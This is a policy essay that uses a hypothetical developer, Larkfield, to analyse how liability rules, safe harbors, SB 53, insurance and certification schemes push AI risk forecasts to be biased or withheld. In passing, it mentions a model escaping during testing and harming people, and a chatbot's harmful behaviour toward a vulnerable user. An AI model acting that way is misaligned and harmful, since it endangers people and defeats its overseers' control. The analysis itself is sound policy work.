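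The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later trial of whether access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

Forecasts made in spring 2026 soon looked too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on April 20. It asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes,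 with more than seven months of the year left.

Some people who expected very fast progress have erred in the other direction, by overestimating its pace. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Yet people who expect fast progress can also underestimate it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten forecasts from January and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

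Developers' own forecasts are harder to score because they rarely include probabilities. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). More than six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the prediction. The chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI was generating about 40% of code. By January 2026 leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), and in March Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested that AI might be writing 90% of all new code. Amodei's prediction was therefore too early, but how early depends on whose code he meant.

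OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" by September 2026, as it had predicted a year earlier. OpenAI itself chose the definition and measured whether it had met it. It reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

This record makes the date of a forecast important. A developer that in 2022 thought a mathematics gold medal very unlikely has a good defense, because the best forecasters available made the same mistake. If in late 2026 Larkfield predicted slow progress without checking the trend, it would be repeating an error that others had already published. The 2022 tournament also suggests two inexpensive checks, which are comparing a forecast with a simple extrapolation of the current trend and taking the median of many people's forecasts. Individual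 forecasters failed to beat the extrapolation, and the median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. Larkfield would have trouble explaining why it relied on one analyst's intuition.

The record is much less useful for judging the 0.1% itself, because the studies mostly score forecasts of test results, revenue and dates, not the probability of a catastrophe. A plaintiff could use them to show that Larkfield should have expected a more capable model, but would still have to show how much more dangerous that model would be.

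### Would a better forecast have changed anything?

The plaintiff must also prove that the careless forecast caused the harm. Suppose a careful analysis would have put the risk at 0.5%, five times what Larkfield published. The expected loss would be $5 million a year, still less than the $10 million cost of the monitoring system. Larkfield could reasonably have released the model without the system, so its mistake did not cause the harm. If the careful figure had been 5%, the expected loss would be $50 million a year, and a reasonable developer would have paid for the system.

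Larkfield cannot avoid liability by arguing that its managers would have ignored the higher figure, because ignoring it would also have been negligent. Evidence of how developers react to bad news could still matter to a jury. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power it gave to experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. But an increase in computing power for experiments with other models offset about 85% of that drop, so a better forecast may change which model a company works on more than how much work it does.

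It is also difficult to establish whether the safeguard would have worked. *Causation and Foreseeability*, a survey of the economics of tort law, distinguishes causation before the fact, when a careless act raises the chance of harm, from causation after the fact, when the act produced this particular harm. American courts usually require the plaintiff to show that causation after the fact is more likely than not. Economists have also studied proportional liability, under which the defendant pays damages in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm.

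| Chance that the monitoring system would have prevented the $1 billion loss | Damages under the usual rule | Damages under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | $400 million |
| 60% | $1 billion | $600 million |

The usual rule could protect a developer whose safeguards are all unreliable, since each one alone would probably have failed to stop the disaster. Some courts relax the rule in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), Washington's highest court let a family sue over a late cancer diagnosis that had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%, although he would probably have died anyway. It is unclear whether judges would extend that approach to AI.

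A customer that relied on the forecast, such as the bank that connected Larkfield's model to its payment system, must instead show that it would have acted differently if Larkfield had told it the risk was 5%. Internal rules, such as a policy against buying any system with a yearly risk above 1%, would help. The bank's case would be much weaker if it had never asked about the figure, or if it had bought a second model from a competitor that published no risk estimate.

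## Would liability make AI forecasts better or worse?

If Larkfield's careless forecasts cost only other people money, the company has little financial reason to improve them. Suppose a better forecasting team would cost $3 million a year and prevent errors that cost customers and strangers $20 million a year. Society would gain $17 million a year, but Larkfield would profit from hiring the team only if it otherwise expected to pay more than 15% of those losses in damages. Flyvbjerg's proposal to penalize deceptive traffic forecasters depends on similar reasoning.

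The same threat of damages can also lead Larkfield to publish a number it doesn't believe, or no number. Research on earnings forecasts, company mergers and mock jurors gives some idea of how strong these effects are, though none of it is about AI.

### How lawsuits can improve forecasting

Under a negligence rule, a company that did careful work can win even if its forecast was wrong. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can use its own diligence as proof of reasonable care, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued over its chatbot's behavior. The company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Families suing OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If a jury believes them, other developers will learn that they may have to pay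 damages if they rush their tests.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behavior. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, which they can hardly prove without tests and records. He adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence over its executives, because the lawyers can tell them that good testing offers some protection against ruinous damages. Under strict liability, better testing might still prevent accidents, but the company couldn't use it as a defense if an accident happened.

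### Three distortions

Investors usually sue because a company promised too much. In most of the AI-related suits that CRA counted, they challenged claims about AI products' performance, demand or profits. A developer that fears such suits has a reason to forecast less capability than it expects.

Injured people usually complain that a developer expected too little danger, so fear of their lawsuits pushes developers to forecast higher risk. This pressure conflicts with the pressure from investors' lawsuits when an ability is both a product and a hazard. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a security company or a criminal. Larkfield would prefer to show investors a low forecast of its score on a hacking test and potential victims a high one. It can't safely publish both, because each group's lawyers would quote the forecast meant for the other.

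Stating any risk, even accurately, can also hurt Larkfield legally, because a victim can use the forecast to prove that the harm was foreseeable. This gives the company a reason not to make an estimate, or not to keep the evidence behind one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model or to offer it only through the company's own computers, which can log what users do. Downloads make misuse easier, but they also make it harder for a victim to prove which model a criminal used. The developer may therefore face less liability if it chooses the more dangerous release, although a jury could find the choice itself negligent.

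### The cheapest number to publish

The size of the bias depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose Larkfield must forecast its next model's score on the dangerous-capability test, where the threshold is 60. It thinks every score from 48 to 68 is equally likely, so its median estimate is 58. If the model scores higher than the forecast, Larkfield has under-warned and expects to pay $9 million in damages and legal costs for each point of error. If the model scores lower, Larkfield has over-warned and loses $1 million in sales for each point.

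Let F be the probability, in Larkfield's own opinion, that the score will be below the number it publishes. Raising that number slightly saves $9 million per point if the score turns out higher, which has a probability of 1 − F. It costs $1 million per point if the score turns out lower, which has a probability of F. Larkfield saves money by raising its forecast as long as

9 × (1 − F) > F.

The two sides are equal when F = 0.9. Larkfield therefore minimizes its expected cost by forecasting 66, the 90th percentile of its own estimate, meaning it thinks the score has a 90% chance of staying below that number.

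| Published forecast | Expected cost of under-warning | Expected cost of over-warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (median) | $22.5 million | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 66 (90th percentile) | $0.9 million | $8.1 million | $9 million |
| 68 (highest possible score) | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |

Larkfield thinks its model will probably stay below the threshold, but it saves $16 million by predicting that the model will cross it. If investor lawsuits made overstating the model's capability nine times as expensive as understating it, the cheapest forecast would be the 10th percentile, which is 50. Larkfield would publish its median only if the two errors cost the same.

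The nine-to-one ratio is an assumption. In general, the cheapest percentile is the cost of under-warning divided by the sum of the two costs. If good records helped the company defeat enough claims to cut the cost of under-warning to $3 million a point, the cheapest forecast would be the 75th percentile, or 63. If courts applied a negligence rule perfectly, it would remove more of the bias, because a careful forecaster would owe nothing for an honest error. In practice some bias would remain, since even a careful company must pay lawyers and may face a jury that judges it in hindsight.

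Engineers routinely add safety margins, and a cautious forecast can also be useful if readers know how cautious it is. A regulator who knew that 66 was a 90th percentile could interpret it correctly, but one who sees only the number can't tell whether Larkfield expects 66 or expects 58 and fears a lawsuit. If every developer predicts that every model will cross its threshold, regulators also can't use the forecasts to decide which models need attention first.

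Even the cheapest forecast costs Larkfield an expected $9 million. If publishing nothing would cost it only $5 million in lost trust, the company would do better to stay silent. Silence would be more attractive still if plaintiffs could also use the forecast as evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

### Earnings forecasts after the 1995 Act

Congress created a natural test of this reasoning in 1995, when it adopted the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. If fear of lawsuits had discouraged companies from forecasting, they should have forecast more afterward, and if it had also made them careful, their forecasts should have become worse.

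Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, examined 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, more of these companies issued sales and earnings forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that the Act was at least partly responsible. Forecast errors did not change significantly in size or direction.

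Stanford Business School (1998) described an earlier version of the research, which compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. Companies mostly added long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news, and many gave narrower ranges. SEC staff had seen little of this a year earlier, when they reported that companies were reluctant to disclose significantly more about the future.

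These results count against the idea that liability improves accuracy, but they do not test negligence liability. Investors had to prove more than carelessness both before and after 1995, so the research cannot show what would happen if companies had to pay for careless forecasts. Managers who forecast earnings also have other reasons to be accurate, because investors see the real figure within months. Larkfield's forecast of a 0.1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss cannot be checked that way, so removing liability for it might do more harm than removing liability for earnings forecasts.

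### What companies do after a lawsuit

Companies that have been through a lawsuit tend to give investors less information. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008) studied companies in 827 class actions over disclosures, filed between 1996 and 2005. Afterward, these companies were less likely to forecast earnings or hold conference calls about them. The forecasts they did make covered shorter periods, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. Those forecasts were about as accurate as before, but the companies' later earnings differed more from expectations, and share prices moved more when they were announced.

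These companies may have had good reason to say less. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) reports that companies that said more in press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in securities class actions. But companies in serious trouble may both say more and have weaker defenses, which could explain part of that pattern.

The total number of forecasts also doesn't show the difference between good and bad news. After 654 suits over earnings disclosures between 2001 and 2015, the sued companies gave fewer and later forecasts of good news, and more and earlier forecasts of bad news, than similar companies that had not been sued. Most of these suits followed a disappointment, so managers had learned that optimism was the error more likely to get them sued, and they shifted their forecasts in the direction that the percentile calculation predicts.

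A greater threat of litigation can lead companies to issue more forecasts. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes research by Joel Houston and three colleagues on a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling that unexpectedly made shareholder suits harder to bring in California and eight other western states. Houston's team compared 467 companies there with 467 similar companies elsewhere, over the four years before and after the ruling. The two groups had issued about the same number of forecasts before the ruling. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The difference began to reverse after the Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard in 2007.

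This is stronger evidence than a comparison of the years before and after the 1995 Act, because a boom in technology shares would have affected both groups. The two results can both be right. The safe harbor mainly made it safer for companies to issue forecasts, while the Ninth Circuit's ruling also made it safer to stay silent, because it protected companies that investors accused of hiding bad news.

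For AI developers, the effect of liability would depend on whether someone can sue over a missing forecast. A public company that hides falling sales will eventually have to report them, and its shares will drop, but a developer that says nothing about a 2% chance of catastrophe this year will probably have nothing to report at the end of it, because the catastrophe probably won't have happened. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie* ruling also stops investors from using Rule 10b-5 to sue over a pure omission. When it isn't offering shares, a developer that fears investor suits is more likely to disclose less than to add warnings.

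### Promises by companies without a record

The closest business comparison to long-range AI forecasts is forecasts about companies that merge with special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs. A SPAC sells shares to the public before it has a business, then merges with a private company, which becomes publicly traded without a conventional initial public offering. Many of these private companies had new technology and little revenue, so investors had to rely on predictions.

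About 80% of SPAC mergers came with financial projections, and nearly all of those included revenue, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022). The projections covered almost four years on average, while established public companies rarely share projections for more than one or two. The later journal version, published under the same title, covers mergers from 2004 through 2021. Among companies whose later revenue was observable, only 35% met or beat their projections, and the share was lower for long-range projections. Projected revenue growth was about three times what comparable companies achieved.

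If the projections had been unbiased medians, about half the companies should have met them, apart from shocks that affected everyone. A number that only 35% of companies reach is roughly the 65th percentile of the results. Under the earlier formula, a well-informed company would choose that percentile if a projection that was too low cost it almost twice as much as one that was too high. That seems plausible for a company trying to complete a merger, although overconfidence could produce the same pattern.

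Individual investors, the people least able to check the projections, may have trusted them most. In *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar found that when SPACs forecast higher growth, individual investors traded more and returns around the announcement were higher. They found only limited evidence that institutions responded.

Many companies and their advisers believed that the 1995 safe harbor covered these projections. The statute excludes blank-check companies, but the SEC's definition of that term left out most SPACs. In January 2024 the SEC widened the definition, which removed the protection. It also required companies to disclose the main assumptions behind their projections, and made the private company in the merger legally responsible for the registration statement.

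The change will not clearly show whether liability improves accuracy, because SPAC mergers had already become much rarer by 2024, the SEC changed several rules at once, and nobody can fully check a four-year projection from that year until 2028. The older record may also be skewed, because companies with unusually ambitious plans may have chosen SPACs so that they could advertise them. But Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, reports that companies tended to project less, and over shorter periods, once they had merged. By then they had less to gain from a dramatic projection, and investors could compare new projections with actual results.

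AI developers that need money have a similar reason to exaggerate what future models will do, and their investors have even less history to check the forecasts against. The SPAC record therefore supports liability for promotional capability forecasts made during a sale of shares. It provides little evidence about forecasts of danger, because a company selling shares has no comparable reason to exaggerate those.

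### Mock jurors and companies that weighed a risk

The fear that a risk analysis will anger a jury has some basis in past verdicts. In 1973 an engineer at General Motors estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 for each car on the road, valuing each life at $200,000. Plaintiffs later used his memo in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. They argued that the company could have prevented the fire by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, and one juror complained that the company treated people like statistics. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

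In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015) summarizes two experiments on whether jurors would react better to a sound analysis. Nearly 700 jury-eligible adults read about a carmaker that had not spent $40 million on a safer electrical system, which would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $4 million per life. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Viscusi varied what the company had done before deciding and asked each person whether to add punitive damages.

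| What the company had done | Share who favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the government did | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
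| Analysis, plus an account of how earlier ones had led to safer cars | 76% | $1 million |

At $3 million per life, the safer system was worth $30 million and cost $40 million, so the company was not careless under the Hand formula. Jurors still favored a larger award against it than against the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi suspects the $3 million became an anchor, a number the jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. The company fared better when it explained how it used such analyses. The last two groups had only about 100 people each, so part of the drop from 85% to 76% may be chance.

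Critics accepted the finding but questioned its meaning. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun argued that it did not show hindsight bias, because everyone in the experiment knew about the accident and only the company's conduct varied. The jurors might have thought it wrong to trade lives for money. He added that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it would be in a trial, where jurors hear opposing lawyers and deliberate together.

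Feigenson (2003) reviewed the book in which the research appeared in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* He noted that ExxonMobil, which was then fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill, had paid for part of the research, but he judged the work on its merits. He thought the findings were valuable but objected that the authors treated punitive damages only as a way to encourage efficient precautions. Jurors may also award these damages as retribution for conduct they consider reprehensible.

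Larkfield would be in much the same position as the carmaker if it compared a $1 million expected loss with the $10 million cost of a monitoring system and decided not to build the system. A jury might react less strongly if the loss was mainly property damage, since Larkfield would not have put a price on anyone's life. The experiments did not include a company that forecast a danger and then paid for the safeguard, or one whose chief executive had warned the public about the industry. The results therefore give companies more reason to fear cost-benefit memos than risk forecasts in general.

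They also can't show whether companies respond by thinking less about risk. Viscusi offers General Motors as a possible example. A company memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". The company later took years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, and its investigation of the delay mentioned no systematic study of the switch's safety. Viscusi thinks earlier verdicts helped create this culture, but he acknowledges that this is unproven.

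### Does SB 53 reward silence?

California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer might decide that it is safest to say nothing. Readers debated this in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written after the governor signed the bill in September 2025. One reader argued that the ban discourages companies from discussing catastrophic risk, especially when their views differ from prevailing opinion. Another replied that the law exempts honest and reasonable statements. The first reader answered that saying nothing in interviews and blog posts was probably still safer.

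The summary's author pointed out that large developers can't avoid the subject, because SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments for each new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The critic accepted that this might make the law beneficial overall, but maintained that the ban discourages voluntary statements.

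Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different documents. Larkfield can't leave catastrophic risk out of its published summary, though its chief executive can decline to discuss it on a podcast. Even in the summary, Larkfield could replace "0.1% a year" with "we consider the risk low" and probably still comply, and a plaintiff would find the vaguer sentence harder to attack. Similarly, the companies that Rogers and Van Buskirk studied kept forecasting but gave fewer numbers.

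SB 53 alone gives developers only a weak incentive, because its penalties are small and it may not cover predictions about AI in general. They have more to fear from consumer-protection suits and injury claims, in which plaintiffs can quote the same statements.

### What developers did in 2026

The risk of liability did not stop Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from making alarming predictions. He published his warning about a botnet in September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic then told investors that its statements about AI risk could be used against it in court, and Amodei published another essay about AI's dangers on November 30. He may have thought that influencing policy was worth the legal risk. Warnings about the whole industry also carry less legal risk than precise claims about Anthropic's own models.

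The company was more guarded in formal documents. Its prospectus gave no probability of catastrophe, and its August risk report gave only an upper limit on the acceleration of its progress. The company also redacted information that METR needed in order to publish forecasts of future models. These choices fit the theory that companies become vaguer where liability is greatest, but there are other explanations: lawyers write most prospectuses cautiously, and a developer may redact a forecast to keep it from competitors.

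A better test would use Rogers and Van Buskirk's method to compare each developer's forecasts before and after January 2026, or before and after a major lawsuit. It would need to track the dates, probabilities and thresholds in warnings as well as the number of warnings, because a company can issue as many as before while removing the details that let anyone check them.

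## Rules designed to reward accurate forecasting

Ordinary liability can push Larkfield to lower a forecast for investors, raise it for possible victims, or never write it down. Legislators and scholars have proposed rules that would remove some of these pressures. A few would protect forecasts that meet certain conditions, others would keep them from plaintiffs, and strict liability would make their quality legally irrelevant.

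### A safe harbor with a score

The 1995 safe harbor protects a company's forecasts if they carry adequate warnings, however poor the forecasts are. A legislature could instead protect developers that publish a probability, the method behind it and a date by which anyone could check the result. An independent body would later score the forecast. Nobody could sue over the forecast or use it to prove that a harm was foreseeable, but victims could still sue over the model itself and use the underlying test results as evidence.

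No legislature is known to have considered a rule that scores forecasts for accuracy. The closest proposal is Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, tentatively endorsed the bill. But VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports his objection that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

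Larkfield thinks its next model is equally likely to get any score from 48 to 68 on the dangerous-capability test, so it sees a 40% chance of crossing the threshold of 60. Suppose the safe harbor charges a fee of $35 million multiplied by the forecast's Brier score. If Larkfield publishes a probability of q, its expected score is

0.4(1 − q)² + 0.6q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.4)².

| Published chance of crossing | Expected score | Expected fee |
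|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | $11.6 million |
| 40% | 0.24 | $8.4 million |
| 50% | 0.25 | $8.8 million |
| 90% | 0.49 | $17.2 million |

Larkfield minimizes its expected fee by reporting its honest forecast, and it also has a reason to make that forecast more accurate. Suppose a better forecasting team, which costs $3 million a year, could tell whether the true chance was 10% or 70%, when both were equally likely beforehand. The expected score would fall to 0.15 and the expected fee to about $5.3 million, saving just enough to pay for the team.

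A pass mark would defeat the purpose of the design. If Larkfield lost its protection only when a forecast scored above 0.25, it could forecast 50% every time, score exactly 0.25 whatever happened, and keep its protection without telling readers anything. Larkfield might also prefer not to publish a forecast, which cost it only $5 million in lost trust in the earlier example. A flat credit of $5 million per forecast would cut the expected fee to $3.4 million without changing which probability minimizes it. The government would then have to choose the questions, because developers would otherwise collect credits for predicting the obvious.

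Scoring gives forecasters almost no incentive to be accurate about rare disasters. If the right yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss is 5%, publishing 0.1% instead raises Larkfield's expected fee by only about $84,000. Protecting that forecast from lawsuits would replace a stronger incentive with a trivial one. The safe harbor should therefore cover only forecasts that can soon be checked against events, and the 0.1% forecast should remain subject to ordinary law. Larkfield could also make its own capability forecast come true by delaying the next model or testing it less rigorously, so an outsider would have to run the test on a fixed date.

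### A duty to correct

People may still rely on a January forecast in June, after Larkfield's testers have learned something that undermines it. English contract law already requires people to correct earlier statements in some negotiations. In January 1934 a doctor selling his practice told the buyer it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract in May, the practice's income had almost disappeared. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the Court of Appeal let the buyer cancel the sale because the doctor had not disclosed the change.

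American securities law is less demanding. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a company must correct a statement of past fact if it discovers that the statement was wrong when made. But the court refused to make companies update forecasts that later events make inaccurate. Under these rules, Larkfield would have to correct its account of its January tests if it found in March that they had skipped an attack they supposedly included, but it could leave its forecast unchanged if someone invented a new attack in March. A statute could close this gap by requiring developers to revise any published probability that new evidence changes by, say, ten percentage points.

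Larkfield could then no longer benefit from an outdated reassurance. But it would have more reason to be vague from the start, because "we consider the risk low" seldom needs revising. It could also avoid corrections by not looking for new evidence, though a fixed timetable for new tests would make that harder. Legislators could bar courts from accepting a correction as proof of negligence, just as courts do not accept a repair after an accident as proof.

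### Keeping the analysis from plaintiffs

Hospital staff who write down a mistake may be creating evidence for a malpractice suit. Congress addressed this in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. According to *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the act was meant to encourage people to report and analyze medical errors.

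The act protects analyses that hospitals prepare for officially listed patient safety organizations. Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* (2010), plaintiffs cannot demand this material or use it in court. A judge can release it in a criminal case, but only after reading it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals may not punish staff who report problems in good faith. The government also pools reports, with identifying details removed, and publishes the patterns of error it finds.

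With a similar privilege, Larkfield's analysts could write a memo putting the risk at 5% without worrying that a jury would read it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes what happens in cyber insurance without that protection: companies suppress the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper suggests a milder measure, an easy way to report incidents anonymously to a shared database. A privilege for internal analysis would not affect Larkfield's reasons to shade the number it publishes.

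Protecting this candor would hurt victims, because the 5% memo may be the only proof that managers knew of the danger and ignored it, and without it a claim for punitive damages would usually fail. One solution is to protect the analysis but not the facts. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a guide by the law firm Mitchell Williams, explains that the hospital privilege does not cover some material, including patients' medical records. Larkfield's raw test results could also remain available to plaintiffs, whose experts could then redo the analysis.

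Courts have struggled to draw that line. A Kentucky trial judge ordered a university hospital to hand over an incident report from its protected system if someone involved in the patient's care had written it. *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* (Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville, 2024) argues that courts and litigants misunderstand the act. Staff have little reason to be frank in a report if they cannot predict whether a judge will protect it. Pooling reports would also work less well in AI, because readers could probably guess which of a handful of frontier developers had written about a particular failure, whereas a report from one of thousands of hospitals can be anonymous.

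A developer could instead give its forecasts to a regulator in confidence. Aviation has had a similar system for incidents since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. The FAA generally does not penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Some AI proposals include reports to the government, though mainly about immediate dangers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which independent evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators but could not make payment depend on a favorable result.

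If Larkfield reported its forecast confidentially to the regulator, it would not need a number that satisfied both investors and potential victims. Plaintiffs could still try to obtain the report unless the law also made it privileged. Outsiders could not check it, and a regulator with few experts might accept a bad assumption, as the FAA did with Boeing's assumption about pilots. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing each forecast after the date it covered, so that anyone could check its accuracy.

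### Protection for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes legal protection for developers that pass an outside inspection. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable if a model escaped during the developer's own testing and harmed someone.

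Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. The victims of a telephone swindler cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers likewise should not be liable for everything people do with their models. He also doubts that judges and juries should write the first safety standards for AI. Tort law is also expensive. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half of the money awarded, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

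Larkfield could safely tell its auditor that criminals were likely to use its model in an attack, because the admission would not help a victim win damages. But the plan would also protect Larkfield if it honestly but carelessly put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, since a developer would not lose its protection through ordinary negligence. Accuracy would matter only if the private body checked old forecasts before renewing a developer's certificate.

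The main worry is that the standards would be weak. A reader commenting on Ball's newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, considered a simpler version in which companies following industry standards could not be sued. Under existing law, a company can offer its compliance as evidence of care, but the jury can disagree. The reader saw no reason to make that evidence conclusive when companies with money at stake had written the standards, and expected a "rubber stamp". Ball had already pointed to research that casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies more careful at all. The reader replied that liability, like other price signals, is still one of the better tools available, and thought a version with public oversight looked much better than industry standards alone.

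Under Ball's plan, the commission could revoke the license of a private body that ignored violations. Every developer that body had certified would then lose protection, including the innocent ones, which gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a license if one body had certified most of a very small industry. Ball also offers weaker versions, such as removing the protection for harm above $500 million, or merely presuming that a certified developer took reasonable care. Under that presumption, a victim who proved that Larkfield's testers had skipped an obvious attack could still win.

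Some legislators have proposed similar exchanges. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers that met third-party standards, and warns that too much emphasis on procedure could produce "accountability theatre". An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would require much less. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release would not be liable for a catastrophe unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

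Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage above $1 billion. OpenAI supported it as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to the public. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Under this bill, Larkfield could have published its careless 0.1% forecast and become immune from suits over the loss it had misjudged. In July Illinois enacted a different bill. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

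### Compulsory insurance

An insurer's premium reflects its forecast of a risk, and the insurer loses money if that forecast is too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) proposes requiring the few frontier AI companies to insure against specific catastrophes for about $2 billion or more. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

Large companies often own an insurer that covers only themselves. To prevent evasion, Trout wants to bar developers from using one and to stop insurers from excluding the catastrophes the policy is meant to cover. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse policies far above $500 million, so he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly. The nuclear industry has insurers of both kinds.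 One of them, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and bases premiums partly on what they find.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars. At 6%, Larkfield would pay $18 million a year for $300 million of cover. Insurers typically aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims, so this price implies expected claims of $9 million, or 3% of the maximum. That is 30 times the 0.1% chance that Larkfield published for a larger loss. Larkfield's estimate could still be right, because insurers charge extra when they know little about a risk, and the policy would also cover smaller losses. Larkfield could lower its premium by showing the insurer convincing tests, but not by just publishing a low number.

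Critics doubt that insurers can price such a new risk for each company. Trout agrees that this is a serious challenge but replies that a government agency would face it too. He argues that insurers can refuse cover to a developer that lacks basic safeguards, and that even a crude price based on how widely a company deploys its models would discourage excessive deployment. His case studies only partly support this optimism. Insurers have done fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but badly with ones they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 11.

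Insurance also does not remove the fear of creating evidence. If victims must prove negligence, an insurer can save money by helping Larkfield win in court as well as by preventing accidents. An insurer that covered the whole industry might avoid safety research, because better methods would raise the standard of reasonable care for all its customers. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance works best with strict liability.

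### Strict liability

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Courts would not have to decide whether a forecast had a reasonable basis, which he considers an advantage because the question is so technical. He would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

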